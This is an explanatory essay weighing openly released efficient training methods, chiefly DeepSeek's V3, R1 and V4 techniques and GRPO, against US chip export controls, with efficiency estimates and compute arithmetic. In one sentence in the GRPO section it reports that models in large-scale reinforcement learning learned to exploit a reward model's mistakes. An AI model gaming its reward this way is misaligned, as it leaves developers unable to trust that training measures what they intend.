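# Do openly released efficient training methods spread AI capability faster than chip controls hold it back?

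## What is released, what is restricted, and what "faster" means

Chip controls are government limits on the export, sale or remote rental of advanced AI chips and the tools used to make them. The United States has applied them since 2022, mainly against China. Over the same period, AI laboratories, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, have published methods for training strong models with less computing power. The controls are meant to slow the spread of AI capability, while published methods tend to speed it up. People who work on AI policy disagree about which acts faster.

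Released methods and restricted chips are hard to compare because a method is information and a chip is a manufactured object. A competent engineer can copy a published method's code in an afternoon. But a small number of factories make virtually all advanced chips, as Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026), and new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Training a strong model with the copied code still takes thousands of the same chips that the controls restrict.

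A laboratory can make public its training methods, its models' weights or its models' outputs. A training method is the architecture, learning algorithm, number formats and engineering that a developer uses to train a model. Someone who learns the method from a paper must still find data and chips and do the training. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and they are in effect the finished model. Anyone who downloads open weights can run and modify the model without having trained it. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes a few. The frontier means the most capable models in existence at a given date, and the companies that build them. Outputs are the text and code that a model writes for its users. A rival can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT,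 an early case, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). A company often makes its methods, weights and outputs public in the same week, so it is easy to credit one of them with the effects of another.

Laboratories also withhold methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluator's study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can therefore read about only some training methods, and these probably exclude the newest frontier methods.

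### Compute and the stages of training

Compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train or run a model. Researchers measure it in single arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, that comes to a little over four million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for two and a half weeks.

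Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a predictor on a very large body of data, mostly by having it guess the next token. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The usual measure of pretraining is the loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the loss on another scale. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

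Post-training follows pretraining, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes this stage as where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so an efficiency estimate based on that loss will miss every improvement in post-training.

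### What an efficiency gain is

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as the function f(C) such that training with a new method A′ on compute C/f(C) matches training with an old method A on compute C.

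They write the gain as a function because it may change with the size of the run. A gain that grows with compute is scale-dependent. In their experiments, the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than an older design to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, a difference that a single number would hide.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A laboratory that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method in the example has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because it would have needed that much to train the same model with the old method.

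Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can train a model of a given capability. In the example, anyone with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP can now do what used to take four times as much. The performance effect is that every actor, including the richest, gets a more capable model for the same spending. As a real-world case of falling costs, they cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall. Distillation mainly has the access effect. It brings an existing capability within reach of smaller budgets but, as the Epoch AI essay points out, not capabilities beyond those of the larger model that supplies the outputs.

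### How fast efficiency rises

Early measurements concerned images. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. For language models, the standard figure came from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold fall each year. The estimate covers only pretraining.

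Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised the central estimate to about sixfold a year. Instead of loss, they used a capability score that combined 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score equals k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return on extra compute and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or just under 6.

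Aaron Scher published a much higher estimate the same month in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher found the least compute that any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a mean weighted by his own judgment was close to 60-fold. As a check, he compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one was better and had used about a tenth of the training compute.

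In 2026 Barnett quotes only a range, 3 to 60 times a year. Anson Ho, the first author of both the threefold and the sixfold estimates, now guesses 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He admits in the Epoch AI essay that this might depend on "what I had for breakfast that morning". The spread becomes enormous as it compounds, as the last column here shows for a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

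| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, no distilled models | 6× | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, a best guess | 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 3.9 × 10²² |
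| Scher, weighted mean | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 60× | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

On the chip assumed earlier, the top row takes about 770,000 chip-hours and the bottom row about 1,900, which a small company could rent.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Latecomers can distil the first model, use it to generate training data, or simply benefit from knowing that the capability is possible. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, and the 2025 one deliberately excludes distilled models, so both come nearer to measuring how fast methods improve at the frontier. Catch-up is more relevant to the spread of capability, but it combines the spread of methods with the spread of model outputs, and nobody outside the laboratories can reliably say which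 models learned from which. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also inflate the recent figures because they shift some of the compute from training to use.

The data are thin as well. The sixfold figure depends on a value of k taken from twelve Llama models. Using the Llama 2 family alone would give fourfold, and the Llama 3.1 family twentyfold. Scher's rates range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the capability level. At the level with the most extreme rate, the first model to qualify was xAI's Grok 3, which had a huge training run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with an estimated fraction of the compute, though training methods had not improved tenfold in that week. When a critic said that such outliers explained the whole result, Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The weighted mean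 fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still doubted the method. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) had a similar problem with images in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, where choosing an easy or a hard threshold could change an estimate about tenfold.

Measured efficiency gains are also hard to interpret. If an important gain depends on scale, larger training runs will make methods appear to improve even when nobody has found a new one. Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential or nonexistent depending on the baseline. Anson Ho now suspects that better training data explain most of the measured gain. If he is right, other developers get only part of that gain from a published method, because developers who describe their methods usually keep their data private.

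"Several-fold a year" is therefore a fair summary of efficiency gains at the frontier, and more than tenfold a year is plausible for catch-up. Both figures may be out of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity across OpenAI's models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs and better methods both lower perplexity, so the trend does not give a new efficiency rate, but it is a reason not to rely on the older ones.

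### What chip controls are for

Supporters of chip controls have several aims. In public, Washington has emphasized military use, arguing that advanced chips help to design weapons and run military and intelligence systems, and that a rival with fewer of them should adopt AI in its forces more slowly. Another aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) observes that if strong export controls and very strong security around model weights preserved the US lead, the country could govern frontier AI by domestic law, at least for a while, without fearing that the same work would go on elsewhere. Some supporters care less about which country leads than about how many actors can train a dangerous model. They think control is possible because training needs so many chips, since a government can hope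 to find and count clusters of 10,000 chips but not clusters of eight.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Whether released methods act faster than chip controls depends on what is being timed. As a simplified example, suppose a leading company trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, a rival under chip controls with 10²⁵, and a university group with 10²³. Suppose also that these budgets stay fixed, everyone learns each new method immediately, and training efficiency rises sixfold a year.

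"Faster" can mean the time until others can train a model of some fixed capability. The rival matches the leader's present model after about 15 months, and the university group does so after almost four years. Halving the rival's compute through tighter controls delays it by less than five months. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the delay would be nearly eight months, and at sixtyfold it would be only two, so the dispute over the yearly rate matters a great deal to the dispute over the controls.

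"Faster" can also mean the change in the gap to the frontier. By the time the rival matches the leader's old model, the leader has a new one and the rival still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, so by that measure the published methods have not narrowed the gap. They would shorten the capability lag, the months between a frontier model's release and a rival's model of equal measured capability, only if efficiency rose more quickly than before. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, the gap widens.

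"Faster" can also refer to how many actors gain, and of what kind. Pilz and colleagues distinguish large investors in compute, who push the frontier; secondary actors, such as large companies that add AI tools to their products and smaller ones that build models on a limited budget; and individuals, academics and small groups. A new method may help secondary actors within months but be no use to the third group for years. Open weights upset this order. If the leader in the toy case published its weights, the university group would have the capability that day, provided it could run the model, and rules about training chips could not delay it.

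The answer may well differ for each meaning of "faster". A military planner who needs a certain level of capability, not parity, will watch how long it takes to reach that level. A government that wants a lead will watch the size of the gap, and someone who worries about dangerous models spreading will watch how many people have them. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about a release and still disagree about whether the controls have failed.

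## What DeepSeek published and how much compute it saved

In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that people on every side of the dispute over chip controls cite as an example. It scored about as well on standard benchmarks as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed account of the training, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections to comply with US export rules, and put the cost of the run at $5.6 million. It released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025, and V4 in April 2026.

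### How V3 saves computing

A Transformer passes every token through a stack of layers (61 in V3). Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token on its own and holds most of the parameters. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the large feed-forward block with many small ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

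In V3, all but the first three layers have 256 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert that handles every token. For each token, the layer gives each of the 256 experts an affinity score, which measures how well the token's internal representation matches that expert's vector. It then runs the token through the eight highest-scoring experts and the shared one, and adds up the results, weighting the eight by their scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, on any one token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, puts the training computation at 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. The design does not save memory, because the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters.

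Experts are stored on different chips, so if most tokens go to a few experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalize imbalance in the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small bias to each expert's score when selecting the top eight for each token. For most of the run, it lowered the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raised it by 0.001 for underused ones after every training step. This rule is simple enough for another laboratory to copy from the report.

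Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to generate text. For each token, the attention step computes keys, which later tokens use to find relevant earlier material, and values, which carry that material. During generation, the model caches both to avoid recomputing them for each new token. V3's attention has 128 parallel heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, so an ordinary design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, which is 57 times fewer. Of these, 512 form a summary from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values, and 64 encode the token's position. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, the cache takes 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which also shrinks its cache but by a smaller factor, needs 516 kilobytes. The savings come mainly when people use the model, since pretraining does not need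 the cache.

V3 also does most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed and saves memory and network traffic. An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so if one entry in a large table is far bigger than the others, a scale that fits it will round many of the others to zero. DeepSeek therefore uses a separate scale for each group of 128 activations (the model's intermediate results) and each 128-by-128 block of weights. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up 8-bit products, and the error reached nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 products. To limit this error, DeepSeek's code moves the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the model, such as the attention calculation, in higher precision. In trials on models of 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters,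 the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of 16-bit training.

The remaining technique lets chips keep calculating while they exchange data. DeepSeek distributed each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so every token's data have to travel to the right experts and back. The chips would otherwise have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, divides the training text into small batches. It pairs the forward pass of one batch, which makes the predictions, with the backward pass of another, which works out how to correct the parameters. While one batch's data are crossing the network, the chip calculates for the other. DualPipe requires two copies of the parameters and uses 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, but almost none of the time spent exchanging expert data adds to the total training time.

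### Which of these techniques answer the H800's limits

Nvidia based the H800 on the same design as the H100 but cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips within a server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. It also slowed 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for language models. The H800's weak point is therefore communication, and DeepSeek designed DualPipe partly to address this.

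For the same reason, DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each calculation across several chips and needs constant traffic between them. It also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. In practice, NVLink moves about 160 gigabytes a second within a server, while each chip's connection to the network between servers moves only about 40. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, its data would have to cross the slower network eight times. With the limit, the data cross it once for each server and then reach the right chips by NVLink, so the worst case takes half as long.

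Mixture-of-experts, latent attention and 8-bit training would also help on unrestricted chips. Even the fix for lost precision addresses a weakness of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A laboratory with H100s can use the report's methods to get most of V3's savings without the workarounds for restricted chips.

Chip controls also limited how many chips DeepSeek could use. Zhao and colleagues describe a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a study of how much AI progress depends on compute, DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

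### What the $5.6 million covers

Pretraining took 2.664 million H800 hours, the extension to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The hours are plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over the pretraining hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, an ordinary rate for this class of hardware. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), an analysis for US policymakers, also concludes that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on H800s.

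DeepSeek states that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The 8-bit trials give an idea of how much compute those took. DeepSeek trained the larger test model, which had about 21 billion active parameters, on roughly a trillion tokens twice, once in 8-bit and once in 16-bit for comparison. By the same rule of thumb, those two runs together used about 8% as much compute as the final run, and they tested only one of V3's techniques.

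The figure also omits any failed runs, salaries, the cost of collecting data, and the training of an internal reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training. The rent is hypothetical, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster and had to pay for the hardware up front. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a standard network for 2,048 chips costs $9 million. That excludes the chips and is still more than the whole run would cost at rental prices.

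These omissions make $5.6 million far too low as an estimate of what DeepSeek spent to become capable of training V3. The figure is a better guide to how cheaply the capability could spread, because a newcomer who copies a published method does not have to repeat all the experiments behind it. The newcomer still needs data, skilled engineers and about 2,000 chips for two months.

### The comparison with Llama

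Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many GPU hours as V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* makes this comparison, rates V3 as equal to or better than Llama, and infers that better methods could keep raising capabilities even if compute stopped growing. The inference is reasonable, but this ratio is not V3's compute-equivalent gain.

Most of the gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama needs 9.8 times as many operations per token as V3, so if the two models trained on similar amounts of text, all other differences together account for a factor of little more than 1.1. Mixture-of-experts models were not new in 2024, and DeepSeek's own report treats GShard, a design from 2021, as the traditional version. V3 would have looked much less exceptional compared with another mixture-of-experts model. The small remaining factor also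 suggests that 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling did not make DeepSeek's chips much faster than Meta's. These techniques probably kept a model with heavy communication needs running on poorly connected chips about as efficiently as a dense model runs on H100s.

Other differences muddy the comparison further:

- An H100 hour and an H800 hour are not the same thing, and Meta ran up to 16,000 chips at once, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Larger clusters tend to lose more time to coordination and breakdowns.
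- V3 came out five months later. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, ordinary progress over five months is worth a factor of about two.
- DeepSeek ran the comparison between the two base models itself, with its own evaluation software.
- The training data were different. DeepSeek later acknowledged that some of the web pages in V3's data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may owe part of its ability to another company's outputs and not to its training method.

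A proper measurement would train both designs on the same data until they reached the same score.

### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek's other influential method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), is used in post-training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about a small mathematics model, introduced GRPO, and DeepSeek then applied it on a large scale to R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* later published, describes the result.

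In reinforcement learning, how strongly an answer is rewarded depends on how its score compares with an expected score, the baseline, because a right answer to an easy question teaches the model little. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. The value model is usually about as large as the language model being trained, so it adds greatly to the memory and compute that training needs. Its predictions are also poor for long reasoning, in which the language model may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier.

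GRPO takes the baseline from the model's own attempts. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each gets a reward rᵢ. The advantage of answer i, which determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the question is 17 × 23 and the model answers 391, 381, 371 and 401. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the other three somewhat less likely, and a cap limits how far one update can go. If three answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong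 one −1.73, so rare successes and rare failures have the largest effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the training recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a variant of GRPO, filters such groups out.

GRPO saves the compute that a value model would use. For R1's reasoning tasks, DeepSeek also dropped the reward model, a separate network that scores answers, which *DeepSeekMath* had still used. Instead, a simple program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran test cases on code, and gave a further reward for the required format. This saved compute and avoided a problem DeepSeek had seen in large-scale training, where the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The method works only where a program can check the answer, so DeepSeek kept reward models for general tasks such as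 writing.

It is less clear that GRPO produces better models. On a 16-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO therefore mostly saves memory, compute and effort. Generating the answers still takes a lot of compute. R1-Zero, a first version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. In the later part of training, each answer could be up to 65,536 tokens long. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

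Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 GPU hours, training R1 took another 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000, which comes to $294,000 at $2 an hour. This is only part of the cost of producing a reasoning model. It is about 5% of what V3 cost because R1 starts from V3's finished base model, and it excludes preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on other chips. Including V3's pretraining and its extension to longer texts, R1 cost about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also notes that V3's pretraining data contained a large amount of worked reasoning, which gave reinforcement learning plausible solutions to select from, so a team with a weaker base model should not expect the same result.

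Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its own models. The smaller models gained their skill through this distillation, without reinforcement learning of their own, so their success is evidence of how well skill transfers through a model's outputs, not of how easily others can use GRPO.

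### V4 and the difference between training and use

DeepSeek's newer work has concentrated on reducing the compute needed to run a model, especially on long texts. In ordinary attention, the model reads a cache entry for every earlier token each time it writes a new one, so a context of a million tokens means reading a million entries per new token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of compressed attention, which alternate from layer to layer. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, gives the compression rates in its own guide, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). One kind merges every 4 tokens into a single entry, leaving 250,000, and a quick scoring step then selects a small number of these for full attention. The other merges every 128 tokens and attends to all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed to preserve nearby detail.

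With a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. The smaller V4-Flash uses 10% as many operations and 7% as much cache. On a short question, however, attention is a small part of the work, and V4-Pro may well use more operations than V3.2 because it has more active parameters. Accuracy also falls in very long contexts: in a test of finding several items in a long text, V4-Pro scored above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million.

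None of these figures measures the compute used to train V4. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule makes 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. DeepSeek made the model more efficient to run but used more compute to train it. V4-Flash provides some evidence of better training efficiency. It has 13 billion active parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3, yet its base version beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's internal tests. That is a real gain over 16 months, though far less dramatic than the 27% and 10% figures.

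Only laboratories that do their own training benefit from 8-bit arithmetic or DualPipe, whereas anyone who runs DeepSeek's released models benefits from latent or compressed attention, because it is built into them. Zhao and colleagues report that the complete V3 can run at nearly 20 tokens a second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has a single consumer graphics chip.

Generating answers faster also saves chip time in training, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate millions of them. DeepSeek-V4 uses a new way of overlapping communication with calculation, which speeds up ordinary use by 1.5 to 1.73 times and answer generation for reinforcement learning by up to 1.96 times. DeepSeek tested the method on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's, so the saving does not depend on American hardware, although the code DeepSeek says it released is for Nvidia chips.

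### What DeepSeek released and what it kept back

Besides papers and weights, DeepSeek has published several kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a specific operation on a chip.

| | Released | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Architecture with equations, training schedules, lessons about hardware | Results of most trial runs |
| Weights | V3, R1, R1-Zero, six distilled models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash | The specialist models that DeepSeek merged into V4 |
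| Code | DeepGEMM (8-bit multiplication), DeepEP (traffic between experts), MegaMoE (V4's overlap technique), code for running V4 | HAI-LLM, the full training framework |
| Settings | Layer sizes, learning rates, batch sizes, number of answers per question | Exact data mixture and filtering rules |
| Data | Total size, rough composition, a few examples | V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, R1's practice questions and its 800,000 training examples |

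The most important omission is the training data. DeepSeek discloses little more about V3's pretraining text than that it had a larger share of mathematics and code than V2's, covered more languages and had less repetition. This omission matters more if Anson Ho is right about how much of the measured efficiency gain comes from better data. The missing training framework is less of an obstacle because the papers describe its main ideas and the kernels cover some of the hardest parts. Other groups reproduced much of R1's method, but they had to assemble their own data.

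Outsiders also have trouble checking where V3's abilities came from. The University of Virginia analysts think DeepSeek probably distilled a strong American model, because the technique is widely available and the alternative is expensive work by human annotators. They infer this from DeepSeek's incentives rather than from traces in the model. DeepSeek's statement that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs doesn't settle the question, because it concerns pretraining, and distillation would replace the annotators' work in post-training.

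The analysts found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the export controls, but they could not confirm that it had used 2,048 H800s. Testing the claim properly would mean buying the same chips, rewriting DeepSeek's kernels and measuring the speed, which would be slow and expensive. A simulation would be cheaper but inconclusive. The analysts suggest looking instead at indirect signs such as power consumption, materials and staffing. A government cannot tell from the model alone whether a rival found better methods or obtained better chips.

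## The view that released methods outrun chip controls

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made this case in *Whack-a-Chip* a month before DeepSeek-V3 was released. They described Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent trained it on Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that US rules then allowed Nvidia to sell in China, and used software to make up for the chip's limits. The Berkeley researchers concluded that better software can overcome export rules based on hardware thresholds.

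DeepSeek brought the argument to a much wider audience. In *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025), John Villasenor begins with two familiar weaknesses of the controls: a black market in restricted chips and the possibility of using chips located in other countries. He thinks a more fundamental weakness is that Chinese engineers are learning to train strong models with less computing. He would rather the United States stay ahead through investment and light regulation than try to hold its rivals back.

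In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, opposes dropping AI safety rules to win a race, because he thinks no lead in AI lasts long enough to be worth it. He supports this by discussing chip controls as one of the measures that should make a lead last but, in his view, do not.

### The argument in premises

Put together, the argument runs like this:

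1. Copying an idea costs almost nothing.
2. One publication reaches every laboratory in the world.
3. Nobody can undo a publication.
4. Each gain in efficiency lowers the amount of hardware that a given capability requires.
5. So a fixed limit on chips restrains less each year.

Hunyuan-Large illustrates how easily training methods spread across borders. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tencent split the model across its chips with DeepSpeed, a Microsoft software library, and did much of the arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Google introduced in 2019. Training that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers can run up to 2.5 times faster on an Nvidia A100 than training in 32-bit alone. American companies had developed both tools for their own purposes, and a Chinese company working around American chip controls was able to use them.

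Only the description and the code are free to copy, though, not the training data or the methods that laboratories keep secret. Abiri partly addresses this secrecy by pointing out that researchers often change employers, and that 47% of the top AI researchers in 2022 did their undergraduate degrees in China. Confidentiality agreements can protect particular secrets but not the general know-how that people take with them. Methods therefore probably stay secret for less time, though he doesn't estimate how much less.

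Nobody can undo a publication. Abiri gives the example of Meta's LLaMA weights, which leaked in March 2023 and which other developers quickly used to build a family of models. Methods are, if anything, harder to recall than weights, because engineers who have understood a method no longer need the document describing it.

Efficiency gains also reduce the hardware needed for a given capability. This is the access effect, and even the lowest of the estimates given earlier puts it at threefold a year. Abiri's own figures are less useful. He cites a fall in the cost of training a GPT-3-level model from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, which is also about threefold a year, but his source is a technology website, and cheaper hardware may explain part of the fall because the figure is in dollars. He also cites a 280-fold fall in the price of using a model between 2022 and 2024, but a lower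 price for users doesn't enable a laboratory to train a bigger model.

The conclusion follows for any fixed capability. Suppose a chip limit holds a laboratory to 10²⁴ FLOP per training run. If training efficiency triples every year, in three years the same chips can train a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the figure is 2.2 × 10²⁶. A government therefore cannot permanently keep a particular capability from a rival with a chip limit that never changes.

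The leader can use the published methods too, so the rival does not necessarily catch up. As evidence of catching up, Abiri cites the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the gap fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The United States had roughly ten times as much AI computing capacity as China, so these results are hard to reconcile with the view that chips alone determine capability.

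But published methods are only one possible cause. Chinese developers could also build on open weights, distil American models, and use chips they had bought before the controls. MMLU was also becoming too easy, and two models that both score near the maximum cannot have very different scores. The gap had not closed for good, either. The telecom analyst Xiang Ligang concedes that the gap between the top models "could persist for quite some time", citing the high cost of large training clusters (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

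The argument also depends on the chip limit being fixed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) pointed out that compute thresholds have to change as algorithms and hardware improve. The US government has kept revising its rules. It expanded them in 2023 and 2024, later required licences for the H20, and in November 2026 issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in third countries. The premises above are a strong argument against leaving a chip limit unchanged, but a much weaker one against having a limit at all.

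### If pretraining scale stops being the main driver

The argument so far rests on the assumption that more pretraining compute still produces more capability, and that better methods reduce the compute needed. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers what happens if pretraining stops being the main driver of progress. Governments have treated pretraining as a bottleneck because it takes so many chips and so much energy that they can see who is doing it, roughly predict the results, and exclude some countries by withholding chips. If capability came mainly from other sources, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, more companies could reach the frontier by more routes, and governments whose rules focus on pretraining would be monitoring the wrong activity.

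Caputo wrote in February 2025, when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. One explanation was a shortage of data. Leading models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and one estimate put the world's stock of text at around 300 trillion. He acknowledged that people in the field disagreed about whether pretraining was reaching its limits.

Pretraining does not seem to have hit a limit so far. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen faster since early 2026 than before. The argument is also stronger against some rules than others. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a model that gets its ability from long reasoning could stay below that threshold. Export controls withhold chips whatever their intended use, and both reinforcement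 learning and long reasoning need many chips.

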